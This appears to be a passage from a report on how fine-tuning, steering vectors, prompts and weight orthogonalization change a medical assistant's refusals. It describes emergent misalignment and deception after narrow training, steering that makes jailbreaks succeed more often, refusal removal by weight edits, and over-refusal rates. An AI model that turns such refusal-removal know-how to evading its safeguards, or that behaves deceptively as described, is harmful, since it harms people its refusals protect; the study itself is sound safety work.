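Google's Gemma-4-31B averaged only 0.079 across the behaviours, the second-lowest of the eight models. But it scored 0.425 for deception, while the other seven scores were close to zero. The usual eight questions missed some changes. Averaged over the models, training on insecure code produced a rate of zero on those questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

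Domingues and colleagues also tracked coherence and ability, since incoherent or mistaken replies can look like misalignment. The share of coherent replies fell in all eight models, by as much as 26.5 points in Qwen3-8B. Ministral-3-14B was the most misaligned model, but it also lost 6.7 points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. This may be because the adapters left much of its unusual architecture untouched, so the result isn't good evidence that newer models are immune.

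### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One explanation is that the model already represents different kinds of speaker, and narrow training on bad behaviour strengthens its representation of a bad one. Nadaf looked for such a representation in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical replies twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, and these sets overlapped far more than expected by chance.

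Nadaf then removed these directions from the residual stream throughout a fine-tuning run that otherwise made 27.7% of replies misaligned. The rate fell to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned replies without any training. Together, these results are strong evidence that the directions matter in that model. However, removing them has a serious drawback as a remedy, because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

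Other work fits the idea of a shared structure that exists before training. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five most important attention heads were in the same places in every fine-tuned model it compared. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could use a model's activations on particular questions before narrow training to predict how well it would behave on those questions afterward.

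The evidence is less settled than these results suggest. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. They also found that most of the apparent quick recovery that earlier work had reported after a little good training disappeared once they controlled for reply length. In Nadaf's own runs, the insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for the version framed as teaching material. If anything, this reverses the contrast that the explanation based on intent relies on.

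### Steering that passes the ordinary tests

Steering doesn't change the weights, but it can also affect more than its target. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) ask three questions about whether steering changes only what it should. The first is whether the model keeps its general abilities and fluency. The second is whether it keeps closely related behaviour, which for a vector that reduces over-refusal means still refusing harmful requests. The third is whether it keeps that related behaviour when the requests change, as in a jailbreak. None of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed had tested the third.

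They used five methods to steer four models to refuse fewer safe requests that sound alarming. In the unconstrained version, the examples served only that aim. The constrained version also included harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the vector would preserve those refusals. The table shows their results for the plain difference-of-averages vector. Safety is a classifier's score out of 100, and the last two columns use the same kind of harmful request with a jailbreak text in front.

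| Model | Safe prompts answered, constrained | Safety, plain requests, constrained | Safety, jailbreaks, constrained | Safety, jailbreaks, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 | 60 → 43 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 | 60 → 44 |

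The steered models answered more safe prompts, still handled most plain harmful requests safely, and mostly kept their scores on MMLU and maths problems. But jailbreaks worked on them much more often. An operator who checked only the first three results would release the model. Tests with plain harmful requests, like the one that the largest model in *Refusal Steering* passed, can't detect greater vulnerability to jailbreaks.

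The constraint hardly helped. Goyal and Daumé tested four of the methods with and without it, and on average it reduced the loss of safety under jailbreaks by no more than about 4 points in any model. Most of this gain came from one method, which did little to reduce over-refusal in the two larger models when constrained. The fifth method, the separated false-refusal direction of Wang, Hu and colleagues, has the constraint built into its geometry. With this method, safety on plain requests improved or stayed within 5 points of the original, but safety under jailbreaks fell by 9 to 25 points. Goyal and Daumé removed the direction at a chosen layer and position, so a permanent edit throughout the model might do better or worse.

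They think this happens because a jailbreak moves a harmful request's activations towards those of harmless requests. Steering makes the model more likely to answer any request with activations in that region, including the disguised harmful ones. The evidence comes from two-dimensional plots, which can mislead, but this would explain why adding plain harmful requests to the examples made so little difference. Adding jailbreaks to the examples might therefore help, though the researchers warn that this might not protect against new ones.

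Steering vectors unrelated to refusal can also weaken it. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found this for vectors made from harmless data, such as those meant to produce a particular output format. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one of six models covered, towards an unrelated trait raised its rate of harmful answers from 4% to 42%. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that even random directions can make models comply with some harmful requests. A hospital that steers its assistant only to write shorter replies should therefore still run the refusal tests. It should also test conduct, because *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that vectors taken from narrow harmful training can produce broad misalignment.

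### Keeping steered text coherent

Ordinary steering pushes every token by the same amount, including those that need no correction. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared this with methods that act only where the activations fall on the wrong side of a threshold m. Let v be a direction of length 1 for a trait such as honesty, and let ρ = h·v be the token's position along it. One of their methods reflects the token across the threshold:

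h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v if ρ < m, and h′ = h otherwise

With m = 4 and α = 1, a token at 3 moves to 5, a token at 1 moves to 7, and a token at 6 does not move.

The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion. Uniform steering and the selective methods restored these traits about equally well. But uniform steering lowered Llama's scores on all three tests of general ability, even at the strength the researchers had chosen as best. Reflection, one of the selective methods, preserved those scores better than any other method. A second selective method, which moves every token below the threshold to a fixed target, reduced Llama's general ability when steering it towards honesty, because neutral text often fell near or below the threshold.

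Over five turns of conversation in the honesty test and ten in the compassion test, uniform steering made Llama repeat its own earlier sentences and phrases the most. In the compassion test, coherence also declined from turn to turn. Unsteered models also repeat themselves more as a conversation grows, so an operator needs the unsteered model's figures for comparison.

Honesty steering can also counteract emergent misalignment. Training on risky financial advice lowered Llama's score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, from 56.3% to 46.2%. The two selective steering methods then raised it to between 74% and 80%. The steering vector came from the model before that training, so the training had apparently left the honesty direction intact.

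Herbster and colleagues did not test refusals, and their rule would need changing to handle them, because every reply should be honest but only some should be refusals. If v were a refusal direction, reflection would push the most innocent questions furthest towards refusal. The hospital would have to add a condition that first selects the unrelated requests, as CAST does.

### What longer and stricter prompts cost

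A system prompt can also change more than the operator intended. The student experiment with safety prompts found that cautious wording tends to raise refusals in general. A possible reason is that safety prompts move requests towards refusal inside the model without making harmful and harmless requests easier to tell apart, as found in a 2024 study cited by Cao, Lyu and colleagues. As with steering, the prompt shifts all requests in the same direction, and their order from least to most likely to be refused stays much the same.

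Longer policies can also be harder to follow. The prompt that Peng and colleagues tested worked much less well with four restricted subjects than with one, and the shortest style of prompt in the student experiment gave the best accuracy. Neither experiment varied the length of a policy while keeping its meaning fixed, so their results don't separate the effect of extra words from that of extra rules. The hospital can test its own policy by running the same pharmacy questions with the full text, a condensed version and no policy, and comparing accuracy as well as refusals.

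Prompts can also bring out side effects of earlier training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a system prompt that told it to be malicious. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to make the instruction account for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. The trained model behaved well on the standard questions without a system prompt, but it gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, such as one saying it was a direct and honest assistant. The original GPT-4.1 did not do so under the same prompts. An operator that fine-tunes a model should therefore repeat the conduct tests whenever it rewrites the system prompt, even if the new wording looks harmless.

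### What a test set can catch before release

A fixed test set can detect side effects that appear on requests written in advance. It can check whether the model refuses ordinary pharmacy questions, answers openly malicious requests or known jailbreaks, loses accuracy in any subject, or repeats itself in scripted conversations of ten or more turns. Because identical training runs can produce models that behave differently, the hospital has to test the exact version it will release, with the final prompt and steering strength.

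Rare effects need a larger test than most operators run. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the prompt resembled the insecure code. The chance of seeing none in n replies is

(1 − 0.0041)ⁿ

which is about 66% for 100 replies. The hospital would need about 730 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing even one, and all of them would have to contain the right cue. Nobody can list every cue that a training set might have created, or every jailbreak that users will invent, so these effects need monitoring after release.

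If the hospital runs its own model, a probe can help with both stages. The probe that Cao, Lyu and colleagues applied just before the reply ranked fine-tuned versions of a model fairly well by how much their refusals had weakened. It did so without generating any text, which makes it a quick first check on a new version. Their probe at the end of the request kept working after harmless fine-tuning, so it could flag harmful requests that the assistant went on to answer. It needs calibrating on the hospital's own traffic, because with its original threshold it caught only 27 to 51% of harmful requests from collections outside its training data.

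An operator that rents its model can't read activations, but it can have a judge model score a sample of conversations each week, with extra samples from long conversations and from subjects that were common in the training data. It can also track the refusal rate for each type of request, since a sudden change may mean that the developer has updated the model or a filter. Refusal counts and coherence scores won't detect a wrong dose in a fluent, helpful reply, so pharmacists would have to compare a sample of the assistant's answers with a reference work.

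## Reversibility: who can undo the change, and how completely

A method for changing the pharmacy assistant can be reversible in one sense and not in others. The hospital may want to switch the change off for a single request, such as one from office staff rather than a pharmacist. If the change goes wrong, it may want to restore the original model exactly, or to recall copies of the altered model that it has shared with other hospitals. Further training may also unintentionally bring back the old behaviour.

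### Switching a change off and restoring the original

| Change | Can be off for one request | What restores the original model |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | Deleting the text |
| Separate adapter | Yes | Unloading the adapter |
| Merged fine-tuned weights | No | A saved copy of the original weights |
| Steering vector | Yes | No longer adding the vector |
| Partial orthogonalization | No | A saved copy, or a calculation that comes close |
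| Full orthogonalization | No | A saved copy, or a saved row of numbers for each edited matrix |

A LoRA adapter is easy to undo only while it is kept separate from the model's weights. Once the hospital has merged the two, someone who has only the merged weights, W + BA, can't tell which part the training added. Saving space is a poor reason to discard the separate adapter. In *Heirloom* (2026), which studies personal adapters on phones, the adapter for a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes up 35 megabytes and has about 1% as many parameters as the model.

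If the hospital drops a prompt or a vector halfway through a conversation, some of its effects remain. The model still reads its earlier replies, and a run of refusals may make another more likely. Many systems also store the activations of earlier tokens to save time, and after the vector is removed they would have to discard those computed with it. Starting a new conversation avoids both problems.

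Nobody can take back a file that other people have downloaded, whether it contains a prompt, an adapter, a vector or a whole model. If the other hospitals use the assistant through the first hospital's server, replacing the model there changes the assistant for everyone at once. If they have their own copies, the first hospital can only publish a corrected version and ask them to install it. Some may have trained their copies further by then, and would have to repeat that training on the corrected model.

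### Inverting an edit to the weights

Partial orthogonalization can be inverted by anyone who knows the direction d and the strength a. The edit multiplies the part of each output along d by 1 − a and leaves the rest alone, so the inverse has to divide that part by 1 − a:

W = (I + (a / (1 − a)) d dᵀ) W′

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The formula multiplies the part along d by 1 + a/(1 − a), which equals 1/(1 − a), as required.

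In the earlier example with d = (0.6, 0.8), the half edit turned the output (3, 1) into (2.22, −0.04), which still has a component of 1.3 along d. At a = 0.5, a/(1 − a) is 1, so the formula adds 1.3d = (0.78, 1.04) and restores the original output (3, 1).

At a = 1 the formula divides by zero, because the full edit has destroyed the information it needs. That edit turns (3, 1) into (1.44, −1.08), but it turns (2.04, −0.28) into (1.44, −1.08) as well, and nothing in the result shows which of the two it came from. To reverse a full edit, the hospital needs either the original weights or a saved copy of the row dᵀW:

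W = W′ + d (dᵀW)

For a matrix with 4,096 columns, this row has only 4,096 numbers. The hospital would need d and one such row for every matrix it edited.

Even a partial edit is only approximately reversible, because computers store weights with limited precision and the inverse multiplies any rounding error along d by 1/(1 − a). The error doubles at a = 0.5 and grows a hundredfold at a = 0.99. An exact reversal therefore needs an untouched copy of the original weights. Someone who has only the edited model and doesn't know d and a can't apply the inverse. If the original is an open-weight model, though, they can usually download it from its developer.

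### When further training brings a behaviour back

Glass and colleagues tested whether built-in edits survive ordinary further training. They took five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and made two separate edits to each, one to suppress refusals and one to shorten replies. They then trained all the weights of the edited models, using either SFT on general instructions or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The table shows how many of 100 harmful prompts each model refused.

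| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then SFT | Edited, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

If R is the refusal rate, the share of the edit's effect that survives training is

(R_original − R_trained) / (R_original − R_edited)

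For Llama-3.2-3B, the refusal edit lost (97 − 63)/(97 − 8), or 38%, of its effect after SFT. On average, the edit lost 69% of its effect after SFT and 2% after RLHF.

Only about 0.1% of the roughly 262,000 SFT examples were refusals, but that is still about 260 examples. The same training raised the average refusal rate of unedited models only slightly, from 90% to 94%. SOLAR was an exception. The refusal rate of its unedited version rose from 60% to 79%, so the edited version, at 62%, still refused less than it would have without the edit.

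The edit for shorter replies kept an average of 73% of its effect after SFT and all of it after RLHF. The SFT data contained little that rewarded long replies, so Glass and colleagues conclude that an edit fades to the extent that later training works against it. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the number of refusals in the SFT data. After SFT, the three Llama models kept their shorter replies, while SOLAR went back to its original length.

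SFT and RLHF used different data and training settings, so the gap between 69% and 2% does not show that RLHF is gentler than SFT. SFT ran for 1,024 steps, compared with about 420 for RLHF, and its learning rate was ten times as high. The SFT data also contained written refusals for the model to copy. RLHF used only prompts and scored whatever the model wrote, so a model that hardly ever refuses gives the reward model few refusals to reward.

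Fine-tuning can also weaken other kinds of weight edit. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) examined edits that insert facts into a model. In the worst case, training Llama 2 with LoRA on unrelated questions cut the success rate of 1,000 such edits from 93.23% to 50.45%. Glass and colleagues didn't test LoRA, but this result suggests that training a LoRA adapter can be enough to weaken an edit.

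The hospital might edit its assistant to reduce false refusals and later train it on staff questions, with some refusals of malicious requests mixed in. Training on those refusals could bring back some of the false ones. Glass and colleagues edited a general refusal direction, so an edit to a direction specific to false refusals might last longer or fade sooner than theirs did.

### How refusals can return while the edit stays

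One might expect that training had simply reversed the edit. To check, Glass and colleagues compared the change that training made to the edited matrices, U, with the change that the edit had made, E:

share reversed = −(U · E) / (E · E)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If the edit moved two weights by (−10, 0) and training then moved them by (0.05, 3), the share reversed is 0.5/100, or 0.5%, because nearly all of the training's movement is at right angles to the edit. In the real models, the share never exceeded 0.79%, even when refusals had largely returned.

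Training changed what the matrices write along the edited direction d about 2.9 times as much as what they write along a random direction. But the new pattern had little in common with the one the edit had removed.

Further training can bring refusals back because the edit blocks only part of the computation that produces them. Suppose a model refuses when the signals from two routes add up to more than 6. For one request, the route through d supplies 7 and the other route supplies 1. The edit removes the 7, so the model answers. If training then strengthens the other route from 1 to 6.5, the model refuses again, even though the route through d is still blocked.

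Glass and colleagues did not trace such a route. They suspect that the returned refusals no longer depend on the original direction, in which case repeating the edit would not remove them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, provide some support for this from unedited models. Removing the refusal direction from the original Llama-3-8B eliminated 69% of its refusals. After they fine-tuned the model on data that included refusals, removing the direction measured in the fine-tuned version eliminated only 6% of refusals.

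### Retesting after every update

An intact edit therefore doesn't show that the model still behaves as intended. The refusal direction in the activations isn't a reliable guide either. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that this direction drifts steadily during ordinary fine-tuning, most sharply at the start. They consider the drift one cause of weakened refusals, because limiting it made the trained models safer. But Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that similar amounts of drift can accompany opposite changes in behaviour.

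They trained models on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarizing German text and answering science questions. In some runs they added 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 training examples. One version trained the model on supplied replies, which refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones. Another trained it to reproduce the original model's predictions on the same examples. These are the results for Mistral-7B:

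| Training | Similarity to original refusal direction | Harmful requests answered | Hard safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Tasks and supplied replies | 0.718 | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Tasks and original predictions | 0.976 | 46.7% | 18.1% |

The second and third rows have nearly the same similarity, but one model answers most harmful requests and the other almost none. Training on the original predictions kept behaviour closest to the starting point. That would suit a hospital that likes its current assistant and wants to teach it something new, but it also preserves the assistant's existing faults.

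An update's effect depends on the updates before it, so testing each one separately isn't enough. Llama-3-8B initially answered 5.8% of harmful requests. Training on the science questions as the first task raised this to 10.4%, but when they came last, the final rate averaged 47.7%. Small updates need testing too. In Cao and colleagues' fine-tuning runs on harmless data that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance typically rose by 22 percentage points over 200 steps, with 9 of those points in the first 25 steps, after 200 examples.

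The hospital should therefore rerun all its refusal tests whenever it trains the assistant again. If it publishes an edited model, it should ask anyone who trains that model further to do the same.

### When the base model is replaced

An operator that rents a model can delete its system prompt at any time, but can't keep the model running once the developer withdraws it. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports that proprietary models have been retired roughly every 12 months, so operators must regularly move their prompts to a new model.

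The same system prompt can produce very different refusal rates in different versions of a model. *RefusalBench* gave successive versions of Claude Opus a short system prompt describing the model as a helpful research assistant in computational biology. Version 4.5 refused 32.9% of harmless research requests, version 4.6 refused 33.3% and version 4.7 refused 76.6%. Rewording the prompt changed the refusal rates of the two Anthropic models tested by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for the three models from other companies. The researchers think the refusals come from Anthropic's service as a whole and not necessarily from the model's weights. If so, an operator could not have fixed the problem by editing the system prompt.

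Refusals can also change form when a provider replaces a model. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI replaced GPT-4o Audio Preview with another model in May 2026, during the study. The old model refused 81.0% of requests to estimate a child's age from a recording. The new one replied in 34.5% of attempts, but every reply asked for the recording, which the researchers had already sent. They could not tell whether the audio had reached the model. Counting only explicit refusals would still have made the new model look like an improvement.

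A model's behaviour can change even when its name doesn't. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) documents behavioural drift under the same recorded identifier and treats the date of a test as part of what the test measures. So the hospital should repeat its tests on a schedule as well as when the developer announces a new version.

Writing more of the policy into the prompt may help. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that performance fell in 22.9% of cases after an update. Large falls were almost twice as common for requirements not stated in the prompt. If the hospital relies on the model to flag unfamiliar drugs by default, it should put that requirement in the prompt before the next update. But it should choose additions carefully, because models met each stated requirement less reliably as the list grew.

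*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a routine for moving prompts to a new model. Developers run a fixed set of tests on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until every test passes. They then test the ordinary workload and add any new failures to the fixed set. The company Tursio needed about two months for its first migration and a couple of weeks with this routine.

Adapters are harder to move to an updated base model, because an adapter is a correction to particular weights and the update changes those weights. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, trained the base model further on new text, and then attached the old adapter. It worked less well than on the original base model, but better than no adapter. They recommend using the old adapter as the starting point for a shorter training run. They measured task accuracy, not refusals.

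If the new model has a different architecture, the old adapter may not fit at all. In one upgrade in *Heirloom*, the new model has fewer layers, different matrices in most of them and a different vocabulary. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes a way to convert adapters between such models without training data. The hospital would be safer keeping the original training examples, which it can use to train a new adapter for any model.

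A steering vector depends on how a model arranges its activations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that separately trained models can represent the same things in rotated coordinates. A vector copied from one model to another can have the opposite effect unless the operator first measures the rotation and applies it to the vector. The experiments used very small models, but the risk is worth testing for because a vector meant to reduce refusals could increase them.

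Vectors transfer better between versions that share an origin. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors for mathematical reasoning from the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the base version 28% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Computing a new vector after fine-tuning, as Glass and colleagues advise, isn't always better than reusing the old one. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) strengthened refusals in a medical version of Llama-2-7B by amplifying a refusal direction in its weights. An automated jailbreak succeeded 31% of the time before the edit, 25% with the medical model's own direction and 4% with the original model's direction. The original model's direction worked best at the layer where the medical model's direction was strongest. At its original layer,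 the jailbreak succeeded 20% of the time. An operator could therefore try both vectors and more than one layer.

Conditional steering also needs its condition rechecked. When Cao and colleagues applied their original probes to models with weakened refusals, the old threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests when the probes read the model just before the reply, but at most 3% when they read it at the end of the request. The probes still scored harmful requests higher than harmless ones at both points, so a new threshold would probably have been enough. If the hospital fine-tunes a model it also steers, it should read the condition at the end of the request and reset the threshold.

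## How easily each method could be turned to misuse, and who controls access

Nobody can take back a model once other people have downloaded it, and this matters most when the model refuses less than the original did. The argument for controlling access to the four methods goes like this:

1. Whatever lowers refusals for a legitimate deployment can also lower them for people who mean harm.
2. The methods differ in the access and skill they require, and in how easily people can copy the result.
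3. Methods whose results are easy to copy therefore need tighter control.

### Whether a legitimate change helps anyone else

A language model can't check who is asking. If the hospital changes its pharmacy assistant's weights so that the model answers questions about toxic doses, a poisoner who obtains a copy will get the same answers as a pharmacist.

Some changes carry little risk of this kind. Scoping, circuit breakers and the category vectors of Peng and colleagues only add refusals, which doesn't help a poisoner. A steering vector that adds refusals carries more risk, because subtracting it reduces them. Loosening refusals can also be fairly safe if the change is narrow enough. For example, removing the separated direction of Wang, Hu and colleagues led to few extra answers to harmful prompts. The hospital's case is harder, because a poisoner may want the same answers its pharmacists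 need.

An operator's own tests may also understate how easily its adjusted model could be misused. Goyal and Daumé's steered models looked safe on plain harmful requests but had become easier to jailbreak, and anyone planning misuse would try jailbreaks.

### What each method requires and what others can copy

| Method | What someone needs to misuse it | What others can copy |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | An account, or a copy of the model | Text, which works only as far as the model obeys it |
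| Fine-tuning through a developer's service | An account and training examples | Nothing but the examples, because the developer keeps the weights |
| Fine-tuning one's own copy | The weights, examples and computing power | An adapter or a complete model |
| Steering vector | Control of the software that runs the model | A small file made for one model |
| Weight orthogonalization | The weights | A complete model |

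Making a change may take much more skill than using it. A steering vector works only in software that can add it in the right place, but an edited model runs in the same software as any other model, so its users don't need to know how it was made. One skilled person can therefore supply any number of unskilled people, so ease of copying probably matters more than the difficulty of the original work.

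A developer that rents out its model can set rules that no system prompt is allowed to override, and can close the account of anyone who keeps trying. It has similar control over its fine-tuning service, but it has to test the fine-tuned model as well as check the customer's training examples, because training on harmless data can also weaken refusals.

Nobody has that power over a file on someone else's computer, so any tighter control over the file has to be in place before its maker releases it. The hospital can keep an edited model on its own servers and let pharmacists use it only through their logins.

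### The objection that anyone can already do this

People can already download open-weight models and alter them, but attackers may not even need to. Bianco (2026) points out in *The safety penalty*, an article on the blog of Cisco's security group Talos, that attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse them. If so, restricting access to one more altered model would burden honest users and barely hinder attackers.

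The usual reply is that "anyone can" doesn't mean that everyone does. Suppose n people try to use a model for some harm H, and each succeeds with probability s. A newly published model then adds

(n₁s₁ − n₀s₀) H

to the expected harm, where 0 marks the situation before publication and 1 the situation after it. Say that ten people are able and willing to alter a model themselves, that 200 would use a ready-made one, and that each has a 5% chance of success. Publishing the first ready-made copy raises the expected number of successes from 0.5 to 10. If 190 people were already using somebody else's copy, another one raises it only from 9.5 to 10. The objection is therefore strong where equally capable, ready-made alternatives exist and weak where they don't.

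*Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, gives a reason to worry about the extra people who gain access. Any doctor could explain how to poison someone untraceably, yet murderous doctors are rare, which the essay attributes to long training that instils a moral code along with the skill. People who get the ability from an AI system skip that training. The essay gives no measurements of this effect, and long training may also prevent misuse by putting off impatient people or giving doctors a career to lose. Any of these explanations would still make ready access riskier than access that takes years of study.

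Controlling access to the best models may still limit what attackers can do, because altering a much weaker model's refusals doesn't make it as capable. Bianco thinks this advantage is shrinking because open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. He also reports that state-sponsored groups began running models on their own machines after providers banned the groups. The bans evidently didn't stop them, but may have left them with weaker tools.

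Anthropic defends its restrictions as a way to gain time. According to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it first gave its strongest model to a small group of organisations so that they could repair their software before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. On this view, restrictions can be worthwhile even if everyone will have the same capability in a year. However, the benefit lasts only as long as the head start and depends on defenders using that time.

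If the hospital edited a small public model and the edit leaked, the leak would probably add little harm as long as similar edits were already circulating. A leak would be far more serious if the hospital had edited a model that nobody else had.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

Cybersecurity has the same problem as the pharmacy, but on a larger scale. To fix a flaw in a program, a defender often needs to know how an attacker would exploit it. OpenAI and Anthropic block much of this work for the public but allow it for customers whose identity and purpose they have checked.

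OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the programme's expansion in April to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Approved customers get existing models with fewer interruptions from safeguards. Those in the highest tiers can also get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI fine-tuned to answer legitimate security requests that the ordinary model would refuse. GPT-5.4-Cyber can also analyse compiled software without the source code. Because the model is more permissive, OpenAI first released it only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. OpenAI also gave it to government institutes in the United States and Britain to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards.

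The next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, followed in May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not intend to make it significantly more capable. It is therefore a fairly pure example of using fine-tuning to change what a model refuses. OpenAI advised most defenders to use the ordinary GPT-5.5 with trusted access instead, where classifiers intervene less often but still block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

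In August, OpenAI offered two tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Daybreak Blue removes the outer safeguards from the general model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red gives access to a specially trained model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed advanced requests, such as those to develop exploits or bypass authentication.

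| Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards changed the response rate by only half a percentage point, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself refused nearly all of these requests. Further training changed it by more than 90 percentage points. An operator that gets a filter lifted may therefore still be refused by the model itself. The result doesn't show how much filters matter in everyday work, though, because OpenAI built the test from advanced scenarios that a general model is especially likely to refuse. The test also measures only whether a model responds, not how good the response is.

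After the additional training, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing reports about them. OpenAI attributes the lower score to reports that were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

The latest model in the series is GPT-6 Cyber, from November. OpenAI at first limited it to a small number of approved customers because of its potential for misuse (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). OpenAI says it also trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set (*GPT‑6 Cyber*).

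### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic adjusts the safeguards on its general models for each approved account. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers of access and explained that the company's generally available models block most cyber work. The support page Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users |
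|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and the development of tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Some uses are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. The program changes only the cyber safeguards, so if the hospital's security team joined it, the safeguards on toxicology questions would not change.

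Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems. A company that builds a security product on Claude needs separate approval for it. Anthropic accepts some applications for products that give customers only a finished result, but doesn't yet accept them for products whose customers can prompt the model. Anthropic explained in its August announcement that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to the model and can try to steer it towards harm. The risk is much lower if the user receives only a specific output, such as a patch.

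The hospital could apply this idea by replacing free-text questions about toxic doses with a form in which people choose a drug and enter the patient's kidney function. The software would return a threshold and a warning. A poisoner who got into the system could still misuse the threshold but couldn't ask how to hide the poisoning. Pharmacists would no longer be able to ask about cases the form doesn't cover.

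### Adjusting an account or training another model

A company can adjust an account's safeguards without changing the model's weights. It can treat two departments differently and restore the usual safeguards by changing a setting. But the model still has the refusals it learned in training, so the customer may find that the adjustment doesn't go far enough, as with Daybreak Blue.

Training a separate model can remove those refusals too, but the model is then permissive for everyone who can reach it, so controlling access matters more. The company also has to repeat its tests for side effects, as the weaker vulnerability reports show. Stolen weights come without any outer filter, but a thief would still have to overcome an ordinary model's refusals, so the theft of a permissive model would be a greater loss.

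Unlike publishing altered weights, both arrangements keep the weights on servers controlled by the company or a cloud partner. The company can withdraw an account's access or replace the model, but a customer who misused GPT-5.4-Cyber could keep the replies they had already received.

### What identity checks, retention and monitoring add

An identity check changes p, the fraction of askers who mean harm. Suppose p is 2% among everyone who wants help with exploits. A check lets through half of the honest applicants, because the others lack documents or give up, and 5% of the malicious ones. Among approved users,

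p = (0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.5) ≈ 0.2%

Answering is the better policy when (1 − p)B exceeds pH, so the company can now justify answering requests that could do ten times as much harm for the same benefit. The calculation leaves out the honest applicants who didn't get access.

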